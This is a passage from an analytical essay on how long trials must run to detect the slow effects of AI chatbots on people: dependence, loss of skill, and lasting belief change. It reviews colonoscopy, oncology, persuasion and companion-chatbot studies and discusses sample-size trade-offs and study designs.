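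Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had kept using Replika or playing word games without being paid. Sixty-five people in each group answered. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had continued after the trial, and six were still using it. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had continued, and 26 were still playing.

This is the closest any of the trials came to measuring wanting by what people did, though it relies on their own reports. It appears to contradict the finding that a month of friendly conversation leaves people wanting more, but both results could be right. Kirk and colleagues compared friendly chatbots with cold ones, and friendliness could make people want a chatbot more even if they want a friendly chatbot less than Wordle. Many people who say they will seek AI companionship may also never do so. Nobody checked what the participants in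 the four-week trial did afterwards.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the newest and shortest of the trials. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile drawn from a questionnaire. In all three groups, closeness to the chatbot rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation per session, and people came to see it as more useful and more competent. Personalisation made no detectable difference to these changes. In the four-week trial, too, a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations was no more engaging than one without.

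By the fifth day, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people had fallen in every group except the one whose chatbot used the questionnaire profile. They attribute most of the changes over the week to repeated exposure. But answering the same questions on five consecutive days might account for part of the rise in comfort with the chatbot, and the trial could not measure how much because every participant talked to a chatbot daily.

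| Trial | People | Use of the chatbot | Compared with | Questions after use ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | 2,028 | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | Colder or friendlier versions | None |
| Kirk and colleagues, one session | 1,506 | Once | Colder or friendlier versions | About a month later |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Other topics and ways of talking | None |
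| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games | Four weeks later |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 15–20 minutes a day for 5 days | A chatbot without personal information | None |

The results of the five-day and four-week trials seem to conflict on closeness. It rose day by day in the five-day trial, while the feeling of being understood fell week by week in the four-week trial. The timing of the questions may explain this. The five-day trial ended after five conversations, and participants in the four-week trial first answered the question about feeling understood after the same number, on the Friday of the first week. Closeness could rise during the first week and decline after it, with each trial covering only one of those periods. The difference might also come from the chatbots, or from the longer conversations in the five-day trial.

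### How soon each effect appeared

The friendly chatbots were more engaging from the first conversation and improved people's mood from the start. They also moved people 14.48 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, one of the largest effects in the four-week trial. That effect was already present when the team first asked about it, at the end of week one, and it remained stable, so a one-week trial would have been enough to find it.

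Other early effects faded, so a short trial would have made them look stable. After one week and after two, people using Replika reported a stronger wish for company than people playing word games, but by day 21 the difference had gone. In the five-day trial, people whose chatbot had personal information about them were at first less willing to take its advice than people whose chatbot didn't. For the group with the questionnaire profile, that gap had roughly halved by the fifth session.

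The effects that support premise 1 are the ones that were missing after one session or grew over the month. They include the wish for future companionship, the belief that AI is conscious, and reliance on the chatbot, such as acting on its advice or wanting to consult it between sessions. People who discussed their feelings relied on it more than people who debated policy, by 7.21 points in week one and 10.06 in week four. They were also more comfortable confiding in it, and that gap grew from 4.15 points to 9.26.

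These results are clearer evidence that repeated conversations matter than that the passing of weeks does. The team asked about companionship only before the first week and after the last, and about consciousness only at the end, so the shifts could have come after three conversations or after twenty. Whom people would confide in was also measured only at the start and end of the 28 days. None of the trials compared twenty conversations in one week with twenty spread over four. If one week produced the same shifts, these questions would need only seven days of exposure instead of 28. If it didn't, the time between conversations would be part of the cause, as the time between practice sessions is in learning a skill, and extra labour could not remove it.

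Four weeks was too short to see where some of the trends were heading. The gap in how engaging people found friendly and cold chatbots was shrinking by about 0.36 points a session. At that rate, it would have disappeared early in the seventh week, and after that people might have preferred the cold ones. The gap might equally have levelled off at three points.

Longer studies are rare and small. Guingrich and Graziano summarise a five-week study of 149 people, in which those who chatted socially with a chatbot every day became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. The longest study they describe followed 28 new Replika users for 12 weeks through surveys and interviews. It could show how a relationship with the chatbot develops, but not whether the chatbot changed the people using it.

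Researchers have studied the other half of the definition of dependence, difficulty doing without the system, even less. To measure it, they would have to let people use a chatbot until they relied on it, take it away, and see how they coped and whether they looked for another. The four-week trial ended on the day its participants lost the chatbot. The word-game comparison included a month without payments, but Replika remained available, and only six people were still using it, too few to distinguish dependence from contentment.

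## Loss of skill and lasting changes of belief

Someone who copes badly without a chatbot may just miss it, or may no longer be able to do the work alone, and researchers can tell which only by testing the person on the work itself. Premise 1 covers this loss of skill, as well as beliefs that change during a conversation with a chatbot and stay changed. Studies of skill loss need a long exposure, because a skill fades only after people have gone a while without practising it. A single conversation can change a belief, so most of the waiting in studies of lasting belief change comes after the exposure ends.

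### Three effects on skill

An AI tool can harm a skill in three ways. A good letter-writer may accept a chatbot's bland draft and end up with a worse letter than they would have written alone. A teenager who has never written a formal letter may not learn how, because the chatbot does the parts that would have taught them. And someone who wrote good letters for twenty years may lose the ability after a year of not writing any. Strictly speaking, deskilling means this last effect, the loss of an ability a person already had.

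Researchers can measure in one sitting whether a tool worsens performance, by giving the same task to people with and without it. Measuring whether the tool keeps people from learning a skill takes little longer if the skill is small. A team could give 100 people an hour to learn a few spreadsheet formulas, half of them with a chatbot's help, then test everyone without it and have the results that evening. A second test a week later would show how much each group remembered.

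Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, warn that people who use AI to work around a gap in their skills can feel competent while learning less. They cite two papers from 2026, *How AI impacts skill formation* by Shen and Tamkin, and *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance* by Liu and colleagues. Questions like these hardly slow research down, because a team can answer them within days and then test a better design.

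Studying the loss of an existing skill takes much longer, because it requires a trial like the letter-writing one, in which people have months to fall out of practice.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection is AI software that draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

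Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published their study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, they examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced computer-aided detection. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen doctors did 795 of these examinations before and 648 after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found one in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

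The drop of 6 points has a 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Budzyń and Romańczyk said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that each of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so anything else that changed between them could also have changed the rate. The review lists general trends over time, the season and a different mix of patients as possible causes. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports that in the Polish data the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.78 times as high in men as in women. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds once AI had been introduced were still 0.69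 times what they had been before.

The reason for an examination can affect the detection rate as much as the patient's age. In a Norwegian trial, doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients who came for surveillance, such as a check after an earlier polyp, and in 30% of those who came with symptoms (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). If Polish patients differed as much, and the later group had 10 percentage points fewer patients on surveillance and 10 points more with symptoms, the detection rate would fall by nearly 3 points with no change in any doctor's skill.

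Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may have changed a habit rather than lost a skill. During the later three months they used AI for some patients and not for others. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less carefully on a day without boxes, then search carefully again after a week without them. The Polish team described a "negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". To find out whether the doctors lost a skill, researchers would have to test them again some time after they stopped using AI.

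### Norwegian doctors after they gave the AI up

Pedersen and colleagues did test doctors after taking the AI away. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed colonoscopies before using computer-aided detection, while using it and after stopping. They aimed for at least 100 in each phase, and the analysis covers 5,013 examinations. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The team measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which they could record without waiting for a laboratory to examine the tissue.

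| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After they stopped using it, their detection rate was a little higher than at the start, but their patients in that phase were older, and polyps are more common in older people. Once the team adjusted for differences between patients, the doctors were no better or worse than before. The experienced doctors changed little in any phase.

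These results are compatible with the Polish finding. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after the AI compared with before has an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish interval is 0.53 to 0.89. A fall in the odds of between 11% and 24% would fit both.

The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it with other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a drop may occur while doctors use AI and disappear after they stop. Their trial would probably miss a drop that lasted a few weeks, because the experienced doctors' average examination in the last phase took place about four months after their average examination with the AI.

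The experienced doctors may also have relied little on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that experienced doctors may be averse to such tools. A doctor who ignores the AI's boxes keeps practising the search for polyps, so there is no reason to expect that skill to decline.

The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came on average 17 months after their first. Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate adenoma detection rate. Seventeen months of experience should have made these doctors better, so a result of "no change" could hide a loss of skill that learning had cancelled out. Only a group of similar doctors who never used the AI could show how much improvement to expect.

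The same difficulty affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, in which detection rates in colonoscopies without AI did not fall after AI was introduced. The study is the most direct evidence against the Polish result, because its doctors also had AI for other patients, but people can improve for many reasons over three years.

Beginners may even gain skill from training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. However, the study compared only six doctors and did not randomly assign them to a training method.

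### Cancer specialists over a year

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied how skill might fade month by month. They followed staff in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation, through the first 12 months of routine use of an AI planning system at a North American hospital group. The system drafted a plan for where the radiation should go, and staff reviewed and adjusted it. The 42 participants were doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans). The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 working sessions in which staff thought aloud.

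By the hospital's own measures the system was a success, making planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. After a few months, though, one doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist who would normally make three or four plans by hand now often stopped after one or two. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they were slower and less proficient at planning by hand than a year earlier.

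Denton and colleagues read too much into this study when they cite it as evidence that AI use gradually erodes expertise, because nearly all of its evidence is what staff said about themselves. Ehsan and colleagues did ask a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the AI, and report that the dosimetrists took longer than they used to. But they describe this as an informal exercise, give no timings from before the system arrived, and had no comparison group of staff who carried on without AI.

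Many staff thought AI would sideline or replace them, so they had reason to notice or fear a decline in their skills. Partway through the year, the researchers also added a feature that showed who had made each decision and why, to discourage people from accepting the AI's plans too readily. The loss of skill might have been larger without it.

Some of what staff described was a failure to learn a skill rather than the loss of one. The researchers suspected that the danger was greatest for newer dosimetrists who had not fully learned to plan by hand. Lost skills and skills never learned need different remedies, and interviews at the end of a year will not always be enough to tell them apart.

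The study is more useful as evidence of when skills decline. Staff reported duller instincts within the first months and slower manual work between the sixth and ninth months. If these self-reports are accurate, a trial would need at least six months of exposure to detect the decline in this kind of work. One participant made a rule of doing at least one plan a week without the AI. A trial could test this remedy by randomly assigning some staff to weekly practice, but it would still have to wait for the others' skills to decline.

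### When a change of belief counts as lasting

Researchers measure lasting changes of belief with a later survey, just as they measure loss of skill by testing people without the tool. The survey compares people who had a persuasive conversation with similar people who did not. The difference between the two groups on the survey date is the effect's persistence, meaning the part of the effect that remains.

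Suppose a conversation moves people's support for a policy by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The effect might halve every four weeks, or it might drop to 5 points within four weeks and stay there.

| Weeks after the conversation | Effect that halves every four weeks | Effect that drops and then stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 4 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 8 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
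| 12 | 1.25 points | 5 points |

A survey at week 4 would produce the same result in both cases, regardless of how many people took part or how well the researchers analysed it. By week 12, the lasting effect is four times as large as the fading one. A campaign that persuaded people in January would still have half of its gains in April if the effect lasts, but almost none if it fades.

### What follow-ups of AI persuasion found

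In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence tailored to their case. A control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the paper reported that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months" (quoted in Nieman Lab). This was remarkable at the time because many psychologists thought that such beliefs met psychological needs and would resist evidence.

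Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper, and that the researchers said a reanalysis upheld their findings. Phelan, writing for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal, explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset.

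Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the abstract still gives a reduction of about 20% and an effect that remained two months later. Only the paper's first study, with 748 people after screening, included follow-ups at ten days and two months, so the evidence that the effect lasted comes from roughly a third of the participants.

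Changes in political opinion have proved less lasting. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) studied UK adults who discussed political issues with chatbots that tried to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Online participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. The human persuaders ranged from paid online workers to world-champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

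In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is about 5% of its original size and indistinguishable from zero.

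The follow-up showed no sign that the AI's effect faded faster than the humans', though the researchers had some reason to expect it would. The AI sent long messages almost instantly, which may have given people less chance to think of objections, and opinions that people change without much thought tend not to last. The follow-up also makes it less likely that participants had simply been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because people have little reason to do that ten months later.

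Missing answers to the second survey could distort these figures if, for example, the most persuaded people were also the most willing to return. The share who returned was about the same for the AI and the human persuaders, and the AI's advantage remained in the team's statistical checks for this problem.

Another experiment tested effects on behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a professional canvasser and could then give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When participants got a new chance to donate around four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

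The two political studies together suggest which column of the table is more accurate. If 36% to 42% of an effect is left after one month, the effect has been halving about every three weeks. At that rate, a 12.9-point effect would shrink to less than a hundredth of a point after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points. It seems that most of the change disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

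This comparison is rough, because the studies used different models and different issues, and the true remainder after ten months could be as small as 0.4 points. But even 0.4 points is far more than would remain if the effect had kept halving at a steady rate. Nobody could have measured the slow part of the curve in the first month, and the evidence for it came only after the full ten months. The immediate effects were published in June 2026, about three months before the follow-up, so in the meantime readers knew how persuasive the AI was but not how long its effect lasted.

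The conspiracy study does not fit this pattern, since its effect reportedly did not shrink at all in two months. One possible explanation is that people rarely meet new arguments for an old conspiracy theory, whereas they keep hearing both sides of a policy debate. Another is that the dialogues answered each person's own reasons for believing. No trial has tested either explanation, and with only 748 people in the study that had follow-ups, a moderate decline might have gone unnoticed.

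### One conversation and many

All these experiments measured how long the effect of one conversation lasts. Someone who talks to a chatbot about politics every week for a year might also change their views as many small effects add up.

How far people drift depends on how long each effect lasts. Suppose each weekly conversation moves a person by 1 point in the same direction. If every effect halves every four weeks, old effects eventually fade as fast as new ones arrive, and the total levels off a little above 6 points. If each effect instead drops to half a point and stays there, the total keeps growing and passes 26 points within a year, so even a small lasting effect could add up to a large change.

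This calculation assumes that the effects simply add up, and they may not. People may stop listening to arguments they have heard before, or the tenth conversation may work better than the first because they now trust the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the real-world consequences of AI's advantage may depend on how often people talk to it, but their experiments did not test repeated persuasion on one issue. The nearest measurement is the shift in beliefs about AI consciousness in the four-week friendliness trial, where nobody was trying to persuade participants that AI is conscious.

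Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare most experiments on AI's effects to studying diet through a single laboratory meal. Such a meal can show how the body handles food, but reveals little about the effects of eating it for years. To study long-term AI use, they propose methods from air pollution research, in which scientists follow large groups of people and record each person's exposure. Their worked example, on chatbots and depression in teenagers, follows use over 12 months.

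Long studies have problems that single-conversation studies do not. Companies update their chatbots, so participants may not be using the same system in month 10 as in month 1. People who never use a chatbot can still absorb its arguments from friends who do, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Researchers can avoid the updates by running their own unchanging copy of a model, as Kirk and colleagues did, but they would have to keep people talking to an ageing chatbot for months.

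### The shortest study for each question

How long a study must take depends on the question, and some questions about skill and belief need almost no waiting.

| Question | Shortest useful study | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Do people do worse work while using the AI? | One session | The time the task takes |
| Do beginners learn less with the AI? | Hours or days for a small skill, months or years for a profession | The time the skill takes to learn |
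| Do people perform worse without the AI while they still use it for other work? | About three months | The time practice takes to lapse |
| Do people lose a skill they had, and does it come back? | About six months, half of it after the AI has gone | The time for practice to lapse, plus the time to recover |
| Does the effect of one conversation fade away or level off? | Two to three months | The time until the two curves separate |
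| Do many conversations shift beliefs for good? | About six months, half of it after the last conversation | The time for effects to build up, plus the time for temporary ones to fade |

The three months allowed for practice to lapse are based on the Polish study, where the drop appeared within that time. This is a lower limit, because the cancer specialists' accounts suggest that some skills take six to nine months to fade. The proposed study should test people without the AI before they start using it, during those months, in the first week after it is removed, and again about three months later. Half of the participants should go without the AI throughout, as in the letter-writing trial.

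For slow drift, 12 weekly conversations followed by 12 weeks without any would be enough to distinguish the two cases in the example above. If each effect halves every four weeks, the total is about 5.5 points after the last conversation and 0.7 at the end of the follow-up. If each effect leaves half a point behind, about 6 points remain at the end of the follow-up. The two cases differ by less than 2 points right after the last conversation, so most of the information comes from the follow-up.

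Other questions about persistence concern a fixed period, and the follow-up has to last as long as that period. An election regulator needs a six-week follow-up to learn whether a chatbot's influence lasts through a six-week campaign, and a government needs a four-year follow-up to learn whether it lasts until the next election four years later.

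## Whether more participants can replace more months

The study lengths proposed so far assume a few hundred participants. A company with millions of users could recruit far more, and a larger trial can detect a smaller change. If people lose a skill at a steady rate, six weeks of chatbot use causes a quarter of the loss that 24 weeks would, and a large enough trial could detect it. The extra participants would then save 18 weeks, and premise 3, that no faster method works well enough, would be false for that skill. Whether this is possible depends on how the change develops over time.

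### When the change is steady

Suppose each person's writing changes at a constant rate, faster for some people than for others. Researchers collect m letters from each of n people at equal intervals over a period T. They mark the letters, draw the best straight line through each person's marks, and average the slopes of the lines. The variance of that average, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true average rate, is

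(v + 12 s² (m − 1) / (T² m (m + 1))) / n

Here v is the variance of people's true rates, since some people lose skill faster than others, and s² is the variance of the noise in a single mark, which comes from an easy topic, a tired writer or a generous grader. More letters and a longer period both shrink the noise term, while more people shrink the whole expression, because n divides all of it. Raudenbush and Liu (2001), in *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power*, derive the version for comparing two groups, in which the variances of the two groups add.

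The period matters so much because T is squared. If a lucky topic raises someone's last mark by 10 points, it changes the slope of a line drawn over 6 weeks four times as much as one drawn over 24 weeks, and four times the error means 16 times the variance. So if the noise term is nearly all of the variance, a 6-week trial with the same number of letters needs 16 times as many people to be as precise as a 24-week one. If people differ a lot in their true rates, the shorter trial needs fewer than 16 times as many, because the variance in those rates, v, is the same in both trials.

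Suppose graders mark letters out of 100, a typical mark is 10 points away from the writer's true level, and each participant writes five letters. Suppose also that chatbot users' marks fall by a quarter of a point a week more than other people's, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Typical difference between people's true rates | People needed over 24 weeks | People needed over 6 weeks | Ratio |
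|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 2,230 | 16 |
| 0.5 points a week | 265 | 2,360 | 8.9 |
| 1 point a week | 640 | 2,735 | 4.3 |

If participants instead write a letter every week, the longer trial collects 25 letters from each person and the shorter one collects 7. The noise term is then about 46 times as large in the shorter trial.

Raudenbush and Liu planned a trial of a programme against antisocial thinking, using data from a US survey that interviewed 239 children every year from age 11 to 15 about how wrong they thought acts such as cheating and stealing were. With 238 children and five interviews over four years, the trial would have a 61% chance of detecting the effect they assumed. With the same five interviews over two years, the chance would fall to 31%, and over eight years it would rise to 80%. With one interview a year, a two-year trial would need about 700 children to have the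 same 61% chance.

For steady change, then, participants can replace months, but the shorter trial needs somewhere between a few times and a few dozen times as many people. Extra months can't replace participants, because only more people can reduce the variance v/n. If all slow changes in people were steady, premise 3 would be seriously in doubt, at least for an organisation that can recruit thousands of people.

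Few trials of AI are anywhere near that size. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how access to AI changes people's performance. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Most tested performance rather than slow change, but their size suggests how large a trial teams can usually run.

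Automated research labour could help by reducing the noise. If much of s² comes from disagreement between graders, a team could have many AI graders mark each letter and average the marks, provided the graders do not share the same bias. Asking for several letters at each sitting would average out differences between topics, but not the effect of a bad night's sleep. Asking for letters more often has a drawback specific to studies of lost skill. Each unaided letter is practice, so testing people every few days might prevent the loss the trial is meant to measure.

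### When the change starts late

All of this assumes that the effect grows at a constant rate from the start. Suppose instead that people who write everything with a chatbot keep their skill intact for eight weeks, then lose half a point a week. By week 24 they are 8 points worse, which anyone reading their letters might notice. But a trial that ends at week 6 will find no effect, whether it has 400 people or a million. The larger trial is more misleading, because it would estimate the difference between the groups as zero, give or take a hundredth of a point a week, and a reader would reasonably take that as proof that chatbots don't harm writing.

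Raudenbush and Liu give this warning about their own example. Their data covered ages 11 to 15, and they note that the data contain no evidence that change would still follow a straight line from ages 9 to 17.

A change that speeds up smoothly from the first day is easier to detect in a short trial, because some of it happens during the trial. But estimating acceleration takes far more data than estimating a slope. In Raudenbush and Liu's formulas, the noise variance of an acceleration estimate is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the study's duration. Cutting a study to a quarter of its length multiplies that variance by 256 if the number of measurements stays the same.

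There is little direct evidence about whether effects of AI start late. The staff who planned cancer treatments with AI reported slower manual work only after six months or more, but they were judging themselves. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) comes closer to direct evidence, although it tested the opposite change, comparing people who gave up AI for two weeks with people who did not. The groups did not differ detectably in their sense of competence or autonomy at the end of the two weeks, but they did two weeks later, among the 442 people who answered the last survey. The paper suggests that some psychological effects may take longer to develop than the intervention lasted.

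The effect may already have existed at the end of the two weeks but been too small to detect with a few hundred people, in which case a larger trial would have found it without any further wait. Or it may have needed four weeks of reduced use, because the people who had abstained kept using AI less after they were free to return to it. To tell these apart, a team would have to repeat the trial with many more people and measure them at both two and four weeks, so it would still have to wait the extra two weeks once.

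More participants can therefore safely replace more months only when earlier long studies have shown when a change appears, as they have for vaccine side effects, and no such studies exist when an effect is studied for the first time.

### When the outcome is a diagnosis

For outcomes that are events, such as a diagnosis of depression, the usual measure is the hazard, the chance per month that someone who has not yet had the event will have it. The hazard ratio (HR) is the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in the other. If 1.2% of regular chatbot users and 0.8% of other people receive a diagnosis each month, the hazard ratio is 1.5.

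A trial learns about the hazard ratio from the people who have the event, so what matters is the total number of events, d. A formula that David Schoenfeld published in 1983 gives the number a trial needs:

d = 4 (z_a + z_b)² / (ln HR)²

z_a sets how strict the test is, and is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% significance level. z_b sets how likely the trial is to detect a real difference, and is 0.84 for an 80% chance. The natural logarithm, ln, puts ratios of 2 and one half equally far from no effect. Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives the formula from the approximation that the variance of the estimated ln HR is 4 divided by the number of events, d. The ln HR then has to be z_a + z_b standard errors from zero, and solving for d gives the formula.

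For a hazard ratio of 1.5, the top of the fraction is about 31.4 and the bottom about 0.164, so the trial needs about 191 events. If 1% of participants receive a diagnosis each month, averaged over the two groups, the trial would reach 191 events in six months with 3,200 people or in one month with 19,100. Both options require about 19,100 person-months.

Shortening a study that counts events takes fewer extra participants than shortening one that measures steady change. Cutting the time to one-sixth requires six times as many people, rather than up to 36 times. Small effects still require large studies. Detecting a hazard ratio of 1.2 takes about 945 events, or 15,700 people followed for six months. Slow recruitment also increases the number of people needed. If volunteers join evenly over the first three months of a six-month trial, each is observed for only four and a half months on average,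 and reaching the 191 events takes about 4,200 people.

The 4 in the formula applies when the two groups are the same size. CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* gives the general form, which replaces the 4 with 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people in one group. If only one person in ten uses the chatbot, as may happen in a study that doesn't assign it, detecting the same hazard ratio takes about 530 events.

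One month with 19,100 people is as good as six months with 3,200 only if the hazard ratio stays constant. Suppose that using a chatbot has no effect on depression for three months and then doubles the risk. In the one-month trial, the 191 events are split about evenly between the groups, so the trial shows no effect. The six-month trial gives a hazard ratio of about 1.5, which is wrong for both halves of the study but does show a problem. This may be one reason osteoporosis trials are long as well as large. If a drug strengthens bone slowly, a trial of 100,000 people over a few months would mostly count fractures that the drug had no time to prevent.

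### Using time that has already passed

Parikh and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in late 2022. Some people have therefore used chatbots for years, and researchers can study them without recruiting new users and waiting for the exposure. Such a study needs a way to separate the chatbot's effects on its long-standing users from what those users were like anyway.

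One design comes from the study of children. In *Convergence* (1953), the psychologist Richard Bell proposed following several groups of different ages for a short time each, and he published an experimental test of the idea the next year. *Living arrangement dynamics of older adults in Mexico* describes the proposal as a few repeated measurements of separate age groups whose age ranges overlap. If researchers follow one group from age 11 to 13 and another from 12 to 14, they cover ages 11 to 14 in two years and can check whether the groups agree at the ages they share. In *Accelerated longitudinal designs*, Galbraith, Bowden and Mander say the main advantage is that researchers span the ages they care about in less time than a single group would take.

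Researchers using this design to study chatbots would recruit new users and people who had already used a chatbot for three, six or nine months. Following all four groups for four months would cover the first 13 months of use, with a month of overlap between each group and the next.

Using more participants to shorten a study has drawbacks even in child development. *The YOUth study*, which follows children in and around the Dutch city of Utrecht, notes that differences between generations can remain and that some comparisons are between different children. Smith, Dawber and van der Heijden, in *Theoretical sampling designs for a UK birth cohort with potential accelerated design*, found that a small number of groups has the best chance of improving a study. They weigh getting results sooner against using more complicated models and recruiting extra people.

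The problem is worse for chatbots because the groups are compared by length of use rather than age. Every 11-year-old who survives will be 12 in a year, but a person who starts using a chatbot may stop after a week, so the group with nine months of use contains only people who chose to continue. They also started earlier, with an older model, and may already have been keener on technology. Two groups can match exactly in the month where they overlap even if they differed at the start.

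The same problem affects the simpler comparison of long-standing users with new ones, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) shows how large it can be. The study surveyed users of companion chatbots twice, and 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey, about a quarter, had stopped using the chatbot by then. The main analysis counted them as having zero use. When the researchers left them out, how intensely people used the chatbot and how much they confided in it each had a statistically significant direct link to wellbeing, which neither had in the full group. The direction of the effects did not change, and the researchers regard their conclusions as unaffected.

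A team that recruited only current users would have seen the 331 and missed the 108. It could not have guessed the direction of the error either. Some people quit because the chatbot was making them miserable, which makes the remaining users look healthier than they should. Others quit because they had got over a bad patch and no longer needed it, which makes the remaining users look worse.

Natural experiments avoid this by finding an event that changed people's use for reasons unrelated to them. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased product launches an underused opportunity. Companies often cannot give a new product to everyone at once. If limited server capacity means that one region gets it in March and another in September, the second region serves as a comparison group for six months, at little cost. Parikh and colleagues suggest using changes in the law or in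 a platform's safety filters in the same way. If the launch was a year ago and someone has recorded the outcome since, researchers can get a year's result as soon as they have analysed the data, and AI can speed up that analysis.

How the company chose who got the product first can bias the comparison. If paying subscribers got it in March, the early group uses chatbots more and probably earns more. If everyone got it on the same day, there is no comparison group, and a team can only compare people before and after, as the Polish colonoscopy study did with its clinic records. The outcome may also never have been measured. Exam results and diagnoses exist in official records, but no one was testing how well the public wrote letters unaided before chatbots arrived.

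A chatbot update can be a natural experiment on dependence because it can take away something people have long relied on. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the account of a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year, at a time of isolation and stress. Then an update made the chatbot colder and more distant. The user knew it wasn't human but still felt grief, and stopped using it. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a trial that built up this attachment for a year in order to break it. However, users who weren't bothered by the update had little reason to post about it. The post is evidence that such grief happens, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

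The company that ran the chatbot could say much more, because it has records of everyone's use before and after the update. But Parikh and colleagues point out that platform logs cover only active users, so a researcher with nothing else has no non-users to compare them with. They liken this to studying the effects of smoking with data on cigarette buyers only. Users and non-users differ in education. In the US survey of 1,163 adults that they analysed, 73% of people without a high-school diploma rarely or never used AI, against 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Logs also don't record skill, mood or what people do elsewhere, and someone who disappears from one company's records may have moved to a competitor.

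Parikh and colleagues also worry that teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots for support. Measuring teenagers' mental health before they start using chatbots would address much of this problem, but researchers would then have to follow them over time.

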